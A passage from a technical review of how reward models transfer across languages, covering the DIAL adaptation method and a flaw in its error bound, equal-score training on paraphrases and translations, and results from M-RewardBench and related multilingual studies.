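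2. Freeze the language model and adjust the critic to increase the difference between its two averages. A gradient penalty, $(\|\nabla d\| - 1)^2$, keeps the critic's slope close to 1 at source vectors, target vectors and random points between them. Without this penalty, training could make the difference arbitrarily large by scaling up the critic's output.
3. Freeze the critic and adjust the language model and the reward head to reduce the combined loss

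$$-\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_S[d] - \mathbb{E}_T[d]\big).$$

The Bradley–Terry term trains the model to rank English answers, and the critic's term pulls the two sets of vectors together. Wu and Choudhury set the weight $\lambda$ of the critic's term to 0.01.

The critic receives one answer at a time from a pool of preferred and rejected answers, so it has no information about which answers are compared with each other. It also responds to a constant offset between languages. Part of DIAL's training therefore goes toward removing this offset, which doesn't affect rankings within a language.

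### The theorem and the gap in its proof

For a $K$-Lipschitz reward model, the theorem bounds the sigmoid error by

$$\varepsilon^{\sigma}_T(r) \le \varepsilon^{\sigma}_S(r) + \frac{K}{2}\, W_1(\mu_S, \mu_T),$$

where $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are the distributions of single answers with their prompts. There is no joint-error term, so a developer could estimate the whole bound without target labels. That should raise suspicion, because Ben-David and colleagues proved, for a different divergence, that covariate shift and a small distance aren't enough to guarantee low target error.

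The proof starts from $g(x,y,y') = \sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$, which compares an answer $y$ with an opposing answer $y'$. Averaging $g$ over the opposing answers gives an expected disagreement $h(x,y)$ for each answer, and the error in each domain is the average of $h$. If $h$ were the same $K/2$-Lipschitz function in both domains, the theorem would follow directly from the second definition of $W_1$.

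But $h$ depends on which answers oppose $y$, and the two datasets may pair their answers differently. There are therefore two functions, $h_S$ and $h_T$, and the proof never bounds the difference between them. The proof also doesn't account for the order within each pair. If $y$ ranges over the whole pool, every pair enters once in each order. Since $\sigma(t) + \sigma(-t) = 1$, the average of $h$ is then exactly one half for every reward model, so $h$ can't measure error unless it depends on which answer people prefer.

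The folding counterexample, applied to pairs, shows that the theorem fails. Suppose every English pair has a sigmoid error of 0.1, and each Korean pair has the same two vectors but with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The distance between the English and Korean pools is zero, so the theorem would bound the Korean error at 0.1, but the actual error is 0.9.

The theorem assumes a single true reward for both domains, so identical inputs can't have opposite labels. This would exclude the swap if $W_1$ compared the original texts, but DIAL's critic compares representations, and different texts can have the same representation. Another counterexample satisfies the assumption even for the original texts. It has four answers to one prompt, with true order a, b, c, d from best to worst. The reward model scores them 1, 3, −3 and −1, so it ranks them b, a, d, c.

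| Dataset | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Sigmoid error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | a | d | 2 | 0.12 |
| English | b | c | 6 | 0.002 |
| Target | a | b | −2 | 0.88 |
| Target | c | d | −2 | 0.88 |

Every answer makes up a quarter of each pool, so the distance is again zero. But the average error rises from 0.06 to 0.88, and the ranking error rises from 0 to 100 percent.

This could plausibly happen in a milder form. Each English pair contains one of the two better answers and one of the two worse, so a model can rank them all correctly without learning the finer distinctions that the target pairs require. NVIDIA's multilingual pairs include many near-ties and may differ from its English pairs in a similar way. Xian and colleagues give an example of the same problem for search results. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) contain the same six items as (1, 3, 5) and (2,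 4, 6), but the two sets have no list in common.

### Repairing the bound

A correct version of the theorem has to measure the distance between pairs, and it needs an assumption that connects preferences in the two domains.

One option brings back the joint-error term. We can treat a pair in random order as a single input and $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$ as the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer. This probability changes by at most $K/4$ per unit of distance, so the Wasserstein bound of Shen, Qu and colleagues gives

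$$\varepsilon^{\sigma}_T(r) \le \varepsilon^{\sigma}_S(r) + \frac{K}{2}\, W_1(\text{pairs}) + \lambda^*,$$

where $\lambda^*$ is now the lowest combined sigmoid error that any $K$-Lipschitz reward model can reach. In the swap, the distance between pairs is still zero, but $\lambda^*$ is 1, because any model's errors in the two languages add up to 1. In the four-answer example, suppose each answer's vector is just its score, so that $K = 1$. The distance between pairs is then 4, and the bound no longer excludes an error of 0.88.

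The other option is to assume that people in both languages choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with one true reward that is a $K$-Lipschitz function of the representation. The expected error on a pair then changes by at most $K/4$ per unit of distance because of the learned scores, and by at most another $K/4$ because of people's preferences. So the target error is at most the source error plus $\frac{K}{2} W_1(\text{pairs})$, with no $\lambda^*$. This keeps the published constant, but it requires answers with the same representation to be equally good in both languages, which a developer can't check without target labels.

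Neither option justifies using a critic that takes single answers as input. If each pair consisted of two independent draws from the pool, the distance between pairs would be at most twice the distance between single answers. This would justify the critic, with the constant doubled and $\lambda^*$ added to the bound. Real pairs aren't independent draws, because both answers respond to the same prompt. The ordered-pair bound avoids both assumptions, but computing it requires target labels.

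A natural change to DIAL would be a critic that reads both answers together, though even that critic couldn't detect a swap without labels. In search experiments by Xian and colleagues, matching single items scored 0.531 on the biomedical questions even with a stronger, transformer critic, which was still below the result without adaptation. Matching whole lists reached its full benefit on two of the three targets with only about 100 target queries, though each query came with 1,000 documents.

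All of these bounds are also hard to evaluate. Wu and Choudhury suggest that the error in the estimated distance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ examples. That rate can hold for the limited set of functions a small critic represents, but the error in estimating the true Wasserstein distance in $D$ dimensions can shrink as slowly as $N^{-1/D}$, and their vectors have 2,048 entries.

### Accuracy in Korean, Thai and Chinese

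For the language experiments, Wu and Choudhury used Gemma-2b, an open language model with about two billion parameters. The preference pairs came from three Reddit forums, on legal advice, science and simple explanations. Each forum had 13,000 to 20,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. A machine translation system produced the Korean, Thai and Chinese versions. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent, averaged over the three forums.

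| Training data | Korean | Thai | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English labels only | 60.7 | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| DIAL: English labels, unlabelled target text | 66.3 | 66.3 | 65.7 |
| Target-language labels only | 66.0 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| English and target-language labels | 67.3 | 68.7 | 67.7 |

DIAL beat training on English labels alone in eight of the nine combinations of forum and language. It averaged 66.1 percent, about the same as training on target-language labels (65.9 percent). The gain seems to come from the matching itself rather than from seeing text in the target language, because a baseline that learned to predict the next word of the same kind of text averaged only 61.7 percent.

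These were close to ideal conditions for matching. The target texts were translations of whole English datasets, so they had the same topics and the same mix of good and bad answers. The labels also carried over from English, which excludes conditional shift by design, so the results don't account for cases where a Korean reader would have preferred the other answer.

The comparison with target-language labels is less favorable to DIAL than it looks, because those labels are the English ones attached to translated text. Anyone who could run this experiment could also have trained on the translated pairs directly. Training on the English and translated pairs together averaged 67.9 percent, almost two points more than DIAL. DIAL would be more useful for answers that Korean speakers wrote themselves, which have no labelled English version, but the experiment didn't include any.

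Because the critic has no labels, nothing in the loss prevents DIAL from matching good Korean answers with bad English ones. Pretraining probably prevented this. The network already gives translations partly similar vectors, and the model trained only on English labels ranked 62 percent of target pairs correctly, so the vectors were roughly correctly aligned before matching began. In plots of the vectors for Korean legal advice, DIAL grouped preferred answers from both languages together, while English-only training left preferred and rejected Korean answers mixed.

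The evidence is also limited to a 2025 workshop paper that used one small base model, three forums on one website and three training runs per setting. The gain was largest in Korean and smallest in Chinese. Wu and Choudhury suggest this is because Gemma had already seen more Chinese text. If they are right, larger models with better multilingual pretraining may gain less.

### Other shifts and the shortcut problem

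Wu and Choudhury applied the same method to three shifts within English. In the first, the source was Reddit posts that another model had rewritten in formal English, and the target was the original posts. In the second, the source was ten labelled examples from a safety dataset, and the target was the rest of that dataset. In the third, the source was fragments of student arguments, 10 to 100 words long, and the target was whole essays of 200 to 600 words. For the third shift, they measured the rank correlation between the model's scores and human grades.

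| Shift | Measure | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to three languages | Accuracy | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Formal to original posts | Accuracy | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.727 |
| Ten examples to full dataset | Accuracy | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.999 |
| Short arguments to essays | Rank correlation | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL closed the whole gap to target labels in the language experiments, about half of it in the next two experiments, and only 14 percent of it for essays. A baseline that used no essays, and only added a text-prediction loss on the preferred source answers, reached a correlation of 0.562. The difference from DIAL is within the variation between training runs, so the unlabelled essays provided no clear benefit by this measure. Matching the vectors can't train the model to judge qualities that the source labels don't cover, and grading an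 essay probably involves some, such as organization, that short fragments don't show.

According to the paper's limitations section, a model can match the two domains and do well on the source by using a shortcut. Its example is picking the odd item out of a list of foods. Suppose the odd item is a vegetable among fruits in the source and a fruit among vegetables in the target. The model can learn to pick whatever is "not a fruit", which is always right in the source and always wrong in the target. If each comparison contains one fruit and one vegetable, both pools are half fruit and half vegetables, so the critic detects no difference to remove. This is the same swap as in the first counterexample.

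Training can avoid this shortcut. The actual experiment used five categories of food, and the odd item could come from any of the other four. DIAL was more accurate than source-only training in all 20 combinations of source and target category, averaging 56 percent against 32 percent, where guessing gives 20 percent. With fruits as the source and snacks as the target, accuracy was 9 percent for source-only training and 46 percent for DIAL. The variety of odd items probably made "not a fruit" harder to reconcile with matching vectors, and Wu and Choudhury recommend more diverse target data for this reason.

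They also used DIAL during reinforcement learning, with the language model's latest answers as the unlabelled target data. On 227 borderline safety prompts, the language model improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. They had to lower the learning rates during training to reduce instability, which they list as a possible drawback of adversarial training in general.

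Unlabelled target text can be useful without any matching. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used it to create artificial preference pairs, marking a larger model's answer as preferred and the dataset's own answer as rejected. The study tested this on models moving from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news. An eight-billion-parameter model was trained with a reinforcement-learning method that uses a reward model. When it was trained only on the Reddit data, an AI judge preferred its summaries to the human-written news summaries 58.8 percent of the time, compared with 80.2 percent when artificial pairs were used. The comparison favours the artificial pairs, because they train the model to beat the same kind of reference summary that the judge compares it with. Models trained with artificial pairs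 also gave less varied answers. For a new language, this approach depends on how well the larger model writes in that language.

### Training for equal scores on the same content

If a developer has translations, training can use the pairing between each Korean answer and the English answer it translates. DIAL's critic doesn't use these pairs and compares only the two pools as wholes.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested this idea with English paraphrases. They trained a reward model on answers $y$ with human scores $s$, had a language model paraphrase each answer to get $\tilde y$, and minimized the average of

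$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2, \qquad \alpha = 10.$$

They compared the equal-score method with data augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as another training example with the same human score. Suppose the human score is 3, and the model gives the answer 3.5 and its paraphrase 2.5. Augmentation gives a loss of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while the equal-score method gives 0.25 + 10 = 10.25. If both versions get 3.5, the loss is 0.5 with augmentation and 0.25 with the equal-score method. The equal-score method therefore penalizes disagreement between the two versions much more than an error they share.

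Applying this penalty to translations would rule out the swap. If answers A and B score 2.0 and 0.5 in English but 0.5 and 2.0 in Korean, each answer adds 10 × 1.5² = 22.5 to the loss. If the penalty is small on new translations, the margin bound also limits ranking errors. For example, if the squared difference between an answer's two scores averages 0.01, the margin changes by 0.6 or more in at most 11 percent of pairs, so the bound rises by at most 11 percentage points.

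The penalty doesn't solve the problem in the four-answer example. A model that wrongly ranks b above a in English would make the same mistake in Korean if it scored each answer equally in both languages.

reWordBench tested its models on a standard English benchmark and on versions of it altered in 28 ways, including typos, added quotation marks, changes of answer format, and translation into Spanish and back. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

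| Part of the benchmark | Standard, original text | Equal-score, original text | Standard, altered text | Augmented, altered text | Equal-score, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 67.0 | 69.1 |

Equal-score training improved accuracy on altered text in three of the four parts, even though it used only paraphrases and most of the alterations were of other kinds. It also did better than augmentation in all four. Augmentation is analogous to training on translated pairs with English labels, so this is modest evidence that adding an equal-score penalty could improve that approach.

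The equal-score model was less accurate than the standard model on the original text in every part of the benchmark, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues argue that scores on the altered text better reflect real use, because models may have overfitted to the original benchmark. That is reasonable, but a smaller drop in accuracy doesn't always mean a better model. On difficult chat, paraphrasing lowered the standard model's accuracy by 6.6 points and the equal-score model's by 6.4, but the equal-score model started about four points lower and remained about four points less accurate on the paraphrases.

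The equal-score model did choose better answers. An AI judge favoured its results in up to 59 percent of comparisons when each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, or when those picks were used to train a language model.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) extended the method beyond English chat, applying a similar penalty to reward models that judge a task's progress from images and a written instruction. Penalizing the variance of scores across paraphrases of the instruction improved both consistency and accuracy. Averaging scores over several paraphrases at inference helped less, because the averaged scores still crossed in some cases. It also required running the model several times for each judgment.

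*MuRating* (2025) used actual translations to train models that rate the quality of documents for pretraining. Adding translated documents and comparisons between documents in different languages to the training data made the scores of 10,000 parallel documents more alike across languages. This doesn't show that training on translations would make a reward model rank answers more accurately, because a model that gives every text the same score is perfectly consistent but can't rank them.

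Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, measured consistency and accuracy separately for a language model that judged whether answers were correct. They translated each question into several languages and took a majority vote of the judgments. Voting forces a single verdict, but it lowered accuracy from 58.6 to 49.0 percent on a test of causal reasoning and from 67.0 to 50.4 percent on one of commonsense reasoning. It raised accuracy by about one point on the other four tests. Showing the judge its conflicting verdicts and reasons and asking it to reconsider raised accuracy on all six tests.

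Equal-score training could fail in the same way as voting if unreliable Korean scores make the English scores less accurate. The penalty is symmetric, so training can reduce it by moving either score. The human labels anchor the English scores, but the large weight on agreement may explain some of the accuracy that the reWordBench models lost on the original text. A penalty on differences between margins would be less restrictive because it would let each language have its own offset.

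## How well do English-trained reward models judge answers in other languages?

Reward models trained only on English preferences are less accurate in other languages, but they still rank most pairs of answers correctly without any special training for transfer. In controlled comparisons, they have usually matched or beaten reward models trained on data in the target language. However, most of that target-language data was machine-translated, and the English-trained models' advantage nearly disappeared when researchers used a larger network.

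### Aligning a model with a reward model from another language

Wu and colleagues trained one reward model per language and used each to improve language models in the other languages. The summarization data covered German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. People had rated individual summaries in each language as good or bad, so these labels did not depend on translation. The dialogue data were preference pairs in English, Spanish and Russian.

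Each reward model picked the best of n answers. In summarization, it also supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. A judge compared each chosen answer with one from the unaligned model, so a win rate of 50 percent means no improvement. The judges were GPT-4, Google's PaLM-2-L and, for some language pairs, native or advanced speakers. Reward models trained on another language generally raised the win rate above 50 percent, and in the best cases people preferred the aligned model more than 70 percent of the time. On summaries, PaLM-2-L's choices matched people's 65 percent of the time in English and 66 percent in Spanish. People agreed with each other about as often (63 and 67 percent).

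An alternative to direct transfer is to translate the labelled data into the target language and train a reward model on the translations. Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches in summarization on all 30 combinations of different source and target languages, using best-of-n and the PaLM judge. Direct transfer had an average win rate of 58.8 percent, compared with 57.5 percent for translated data. The difference is small, but direct transfer also requires less training because one reward model can be used for every language.

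In some cases, a reward model trained on another language beat one trained on human ratings in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest this happens because reward models pick up accidental associations with particular words. If a Spanish reward model has learned to favour certain Spanish words, a Spanish language model can raise its score by using them. An English reward model is less likely to have learned to favour those words, so they are harder to exploit.

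To test this, they predicted the reward models' scores from word counts alone. Word counts explained 65 percent of the variation in scores when a reward model judged answers in the language it was trained on, and 63 percent when it judged answers in another language. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to strongly support the explanation.

They also tried and failed to predict which languages would transfer well to which. English was most often the best source, but it also had the most data, about 14,000 rated summaries for training, compared with 7,700 to 8,700 for each other language. Neither the amount of labelled data nor a language's share of the pretraining text matched the overall ranking of sources. Of 123 features of grammar and sound, four were related to transfer at the 5 percent significance level, fewer than the six or so expected by chance, and none remained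 significant after correcting for the number of tests. With only six languages, these tests could easily have missed a real effect.

Even a reward model's accuracy in the target language was a poor predictor of the win rate of models aligned with it. For each target language in summarization, Wu and colleagues ranked the source languages by accuracy on labelled target data and by win rate, and the correlation between the two rankings averaged only 0.1. The Vietnamese reward model was hardly better on Vietnamese than always guessing the more common label, yet it worked well for aligning models in other languages. A bound on ranking error may therefore be of little use for predicting how much a reward model will improve a language model.

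### English labels or translated labels

Hong and colleagues measured accuracy directly. They machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, then trained a separate reward model on each version, including the English original. They did this with two multilingual networks of about three billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. They tested the models on a translated English benchmark whose four parts cover chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last three columns show the English-trained model's lead in percentage points.

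| Test language | Network | Trained on test language | Trained on English | Average lead | Lead on chat | Lead on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Llama | 75.0 | 79.3 | +4.3 | +7.2 | +6.9 |
| Spanish | Qwen | 75.5 | 78.1 | +2.6 | +2.0 | +5.4 |
| Italian | Llama | 73.0 | 79.0 | +6.0 | +7.6 | +9.4 |
| Italian | Qwen | 75.8 | 79.0 | +3.2 | +6.1 | +3.2 |
| Korean | Llama | 67.3 | 71.6 | +4.3 | +0.2 | +12.9 |
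| Korean | Qwen | 68.5 | 72.8 | +4.3 | +2.3 | +12.2 |
| Chinese | Llama | 65.6 | 70.2 | +4.6 | −14.0 | +26.7 |
| Chinese | Qwen | 69.4 | 72.2 | +2.8 | −11.1 | +16.9 |

English-trained reward models had the higher average score in all eight comparisons, but in Korean and Chinese most of their lead came from the reasoning category, which consists of code and mathematics. Without that category, Chinese-trained models would have scored higher on the Chinese test, by 2.8 points with Llama and 1.8 with Qwen.

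The Chinese-trained Llama model got only 52.6 percent of the Chinese reasoning pairs right, barely better than guessing. It got 86.6 percent of the English originals right, so it could judge reasoning in English. One possible cause of the gap is that machine translation damaged code and formulas in the training pairs, and the model learned misleading cues specific to translated Chinese.

The English-trained Llama model's accuracy on chat fell from 92.5 percent in English to 54.7 percent in Chinese. The versions trained on Spanish, Italian and Korean scored between 61 and 68 percent on the same Chinese pairs. All of these models were trained on the same content and labels, so the language of the training text must have made the difference. Perhaps English training taught the model to rely on details of style that are lost in translation, but Hong and colleagues did not test this.

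These results also give an upper bound on the joint-error term $\lambda^*$. If we treat the benchmark averages as accuracies, the English-trained Llama model misranks 10.0 percent of English pairs, 20.7 percent of Spanish pairs and 29.8 percent of Chinese pairs. Adding the error rates shows that $\lambda^*$ is at most 0.31 for English and Spanish and 0.40 for English and Chinese. Even 0.31 would be too large for a useful guarantee, but the true value could be smaller if a more accurate model exists.

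Hong and colleagues then used the reward models to train a seven-billion-parameter language model. The language model wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, and the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a preference pair for DPO. The English reward model raised the language model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo by up to 9.3 points. It beat the target-language reward model in three of the four languages and tied with it in Chinese.

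### Is it better when languages look more alike inside the network?

Hong and colleagues explain the English advantage by what training does to the network's representations. They took passages that exist in all five languages and stacked the five last-layer vectors for each passage into a matrix. They then computed the matrix's singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_5$, which measure how much of the vectors' length lies along each of five perpendicular directions. Their measure is the share of the largest:

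$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \sigma_3 + \sigma_4 + \sigma_5}.$$

The share is 1 if all five translations have the same vector, and 0.2 if the vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Compared with the original network, training on English changed the share the least, and training on Korean raised it the most.

The English-trained models were also the most accurate on the four translated tests, averaging 75.0 percent with Llama and 75.5 percent with Qwen. The Korean-trained models, whose representations of the different languages were the most similar, averaged 69.2 percent with Llama, the second-lowest result, and 70.4 percent with Qwen, the lowest. We would expect the opposite if more similar representations always meant better transfer.

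Hong and colleagues conclude that training should preserve the original representations. That is plausible, but their evidence is a correlation across ten reward models, and translation could explain it. Noisy translated pairs might lower accuracy and also cause larger changes in the network. English training might also need smaller changes because these networks saw far more English in pretraining (only 8 percent of the Llama 3 pretraining text was multilingual). A useful control would be to translate the English pairs into Korean and back, then train on the result. If that also lowered accuracy and caused larger changes, translation noise would be the more likely cause.

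The measure can also rise without any change in rankings. Suppose an English passage has the vector (1, 0) and its Korean translation has (0, 1). With two languages, the share is 0.5. Adding (3, 3) to both vectors gives (4, 3) and (3, 4). The matrix with these rows has singular values 7 and 1, so the share rises to 0.875. With a linear score, this shared shift doesn't change any ranking.

A network that gave every text the same vector would also have a share of 1. The measure is computed one passage at a time, so it doesn't distinguish useful alignment from a general loss of information. In the DIAL experiments, Wu and Choudhury deliberately made the languages' representations more similar, which raised accuracy. Together, the two studies suggest that it matters which differences training removes, and that overall similarity is a poor target.

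### Translating the prompt or the answers

A change of language can affect the prompt, the answers or both. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) separated these cases in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested an English reward model on pairs of summaries, using machine translation to put the prompts and answers into French, Spanish and German. Calibration error here is the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and its accuracy.

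| Translated part | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt only | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Answers only | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the answers caused most of the drop in performance. This is consistent with how margins are calculated, as the difference between two answers' scores. Translating the prompt affects both scores, so part of the change should cancel.

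The rise in calibration error gives developers reason to be cautious about using margins as a sign of reliability. In a related test, LeVine and colleagues replaced, inserted or deleted random words. When they changed a moderate share of the words, accuracy fell faster than confidence. The results for translated text resembled those for text with about 15 percent of its words changed.

They also proposed detecting unfamiliar inputs with the energy score $-\log(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2})$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two answers. This score would distinguish an original example from a fully translated one 77 percent of the time. But if a change of language adds 3 to both answers' scores, the energy score falls by 3 and the ranking stays the same. An unusual energy score is therefore weak evidence of a ranking error.

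Keeping the prompt in English may avoid some of the loss. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, tried this with an implicit reward model, which scores an answer by how much preference training changed its log-probability. They started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with DPO on English preferences. To score a Spanish answer, they paired it with the English version of the prompt and an instruction to answer in Spanish, and subtracted a penalty for length.

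They compared this method with three alternatives, using GPT-4o's preferences as the labels. These are the average accuracies for Spanish, Russian, German and French:

| How the answer gets its score | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| English prompt, answer in the target language | 65% |
| Prompt and answer in the target language | 56% |
| English prompt, answer translated into English | 47% |
| Separate reward model trained on multilingual human votes | 62% |

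Keeping the prompt in English improved results by nine points here, compared with 1.3 points in the experiment by LeVine and colleagues. An implicit reward may be more sensitive to the prompt, because it depends on the probability of the answer's exact wording given that prompt. The same sensitivity to wording could explain why translating answers into English worked so badly.

The test used only 100 pairs per language, so each average is uncertain by about five points, and the new method's three-point lead over the multilingual reward model could easily be noise. The test also favoured the new method, because each pair consisted of the answers that the method had scored highest and lowest out of ten, where its judgments should be most reliable.

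Yang and colleagues used the scores to build preference pairs and trained the language model on them for two rounds. Its win rate on a multilingual test of instruction following improved by an average of 12.7 percent, or 6.0 percent after a correction for answer length. They used English prompts only for scoring, and trained on prompts in the answer's own language. That choice agrees with a later finding in *CroCo* (2026) that prompts in DPO training data should be in the same language as the preferred answer.

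### Does the English advantage persist in larger models?

The best evidence comes from Hong and colleagues, who repeated their experiment with the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The English-trained model scored 0.9 points lower than the target-language model in Spanish, but 0.9 points higher in Italian, 0.6 in Korean and 1.1 in Chinese. Its average lead was 0.4 points, down from 3.2 with the smaller Qwen model.

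The lead shrank mainly because the larger network learned more from translated data. Average accuracy rose from 72.3 to 75.6 percent with target-language training, but only from 75.5 to 76.0 percent with English training. English was also no longer clearly the best source language. On Italian, Korean and Chinese, the larger Spanish-trained model averaged 75.6 percent, compared with 74.7 for the English-trained one. The larger size did not improve the English-trained model's weak performance on Chinese chat, where it scored 55.0 percent, compared with 67.9 for the Chinese-trained model.

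In *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar near-tie in mathematics. They trained process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately, on English data, on its translation into one other language, or on a mixture of seven languages. These models also had seven billion parameters. Each reward model then chose the best of 64 solutions from one of three language models. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over the seven training languages.

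| Language model | Each language's own data | English only | Seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 42.5 | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Math | 43.3 | 43.6 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 55.1 | 54.9 | 55.6 |

English-only training scored within 0.6 points of training on each language's own data. Training on a mixture of languages did as well as or better than both, and it led English-only training by 0.1 to 1.8 points on four languages absent from both training sets. When the researchers varied the share of English, most of the gains came when less than half the data was in English. These conditions favour transfer, since whether a step in a proof is correct doesn't depend on the language.

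Two studies of reinforcement learning for reasoning also suggest that English is often not the best language to train on, although this evidence is indirect because they trained language models, not reward models. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), German training data gave the highest average across languages. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found that training on Swahili improved results in Swahili by 32.2 points on average, compared with 20.5 for the next-best language, Telugu. Languages with little pretraining text may therefore gain the most from their own data, but the controlled studies of preference reward models included no such languages.

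The available comparisons of models much larger than seven billion parameters involve generative judges trained on different amounts of data. *mR3* reports results for two versions of a 49-billion-parameter judge from NVIDIA, one trained on English preferences and one on a larger multilingual set. The multilingual version scored 89.0 percent on a translated benchmark covering 23 languages, and the English version scored 88.3. The English version led 69.6 to 68.4 on Indonesian preferences, so neither kind of training has a consistent advantage at this size.

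The result of such comparisons can also depend on where the test questions come from. In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained seven-billion-parameter judges on English data plus data in three other languages, which was either translated from English or written directly in each language by an AI model. The baseline appears to have had only the English data.

| Added training data | Translated benchmark | Benchmark written mostly by native speakers |
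|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 64.6% |
| Translated from English | 78.2% | 62.8% |
| Written directly in each language | 76.9% | 64.8% |

Adding translated data made no difference to accuracy on the translated benchmark and lowered it by 1.8 points on the native one. Adding data written directly in each language slightly lowered accuracy on the translated benchmark and left it about the same on the native one. But when Pombal and colleagues used the judges to choose the best of 30 answers in French, Chinese and Hindi, the expected win rate over the original answers rose from 61.4 percent to 66.5 percent with translated data and 68.7 percent with data written directly in each language. Choosing training data only by accuracy on the translated benchmark would therefore have led a developer to the wrong choice for this use.

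## What do multilingual reward benchmarks show?

Strong generative judges in 2026 are on average 0 to 3 percentage points less accurate in other languages than in English on M-RewardBench, a widely used translated benchmark. In 2024, the average gap on it was about 3 points for generative judges and more than 8 for other reward models. But nearly all of its languages have plenty of training text, and the gap is wider for languages with less, such as Kazakh. Part of any measured gap also comes from the benchmark itself, because translation can damage a preference pair, and pairs written separately in each language may not be equally hard.

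### How researchers built M-RewardBench

Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate to translate RewardBench, an English set of 2,985 preference pairs on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, into 23 languages, apparently counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. People checked the translations, and the team removed pairs with several translation errors or with tasks that only make sense in English, such as finding two rhymes for "moon", leaving 2,869 pairs per language. Gureja and colleagues say they did not test human-written translations, although *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) describes the benchmark as professionally translated by humans.

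The labels carry over from English. To check them, native speakers of three languages picked the better answer in a sample of pairs. The table shows how often they agreed with the English label, before and after the team filtered and refined the data.

| Language | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.1% | 94.2% |
| Indonesian | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| Spanish | 80.0% | 98.0% |

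Most disagreements were in the safety part, where annotators had chosen a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. The team discussed these cases with the annotators and updated the labels to fit what that part is meant to test. The second column therefore partly measures agreement with the benchmark's rules. The first column is closer to what speakers chose on their own, but it doesn't show that preferences differ between languages, because English speakers without those rules might have disagreed with the labels just as often.

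These figures are rough estimates of the share of pairs in which the preferred answer changes, which is a term in the bound for translated pairs. Even the 2 to 6 percent that remains after refinement can matter when gaps are small. Suppose 5 percent of the Hindi labels are wrong for Hindi readers, and a judge agrees with those readers in 90 percent of pairs, whether or not the label is right. Its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86 percent, so the wrong labels alone would create a gap of 4 points.

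A separate translation task has 800 pairs and does not rely on English labels. The pairs are drawn from texts translated between English and either German or Chinese, with five translations of each text rated by people. Easy pairs contrast the best and worst translations, and hard pairs contrast two from the middle. GPT-4o was the most accurate judge on this task, averaging 93 percent on the easy pairs and 72 percent on the hard ones.

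### Results in 2024

Gureja and colleagues tested 23 models. Generative judges scored 3 points lower on average in the other languages than in English, and the worst of them scored 6 points lower. Classifier and implicit reward models dropped by more than 8 points on average, with a maximum drop of more than 13.

Among the ten models with the best multilingual scores, the average drop was about 6 points on chat, difficult chat and safety, and about 2 on reasoning. The table splits these ten by type and shows average drops in percentage points.

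| Category | Seven generative judges | Two classifiers and one implicit model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.7 | 17.1 |
| Difficult chat | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Safety | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Reasoning | 1.6 | 3.4 |

The large drop on ordinary chat resembles the one Hong and colleagues found when they tested an English-trained classifier on Chinese. But the result here comes from only three models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Most of the generative judges were much larger, so size could explain part of the difference between the types.

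A model can also have the same accuracy in two languages without making the same choices. If a judge is 80 percent accurate in both English and Korean, it may misrank the same fifth of the pairs in each language or completely different fifths, so its choices could match on 60 to 100 percent of pairs. Gureja and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when all choices match. No model reached 1, and the most accurate models weren't always the most consistent. For example, Gemma 2 9B was more accurate across languages than Llama 3 70B but less consistent with its own English choices. Most disagreements were in chat. Generative judges were more consistent on reasoning and safety, where the right answer is easier to verify.

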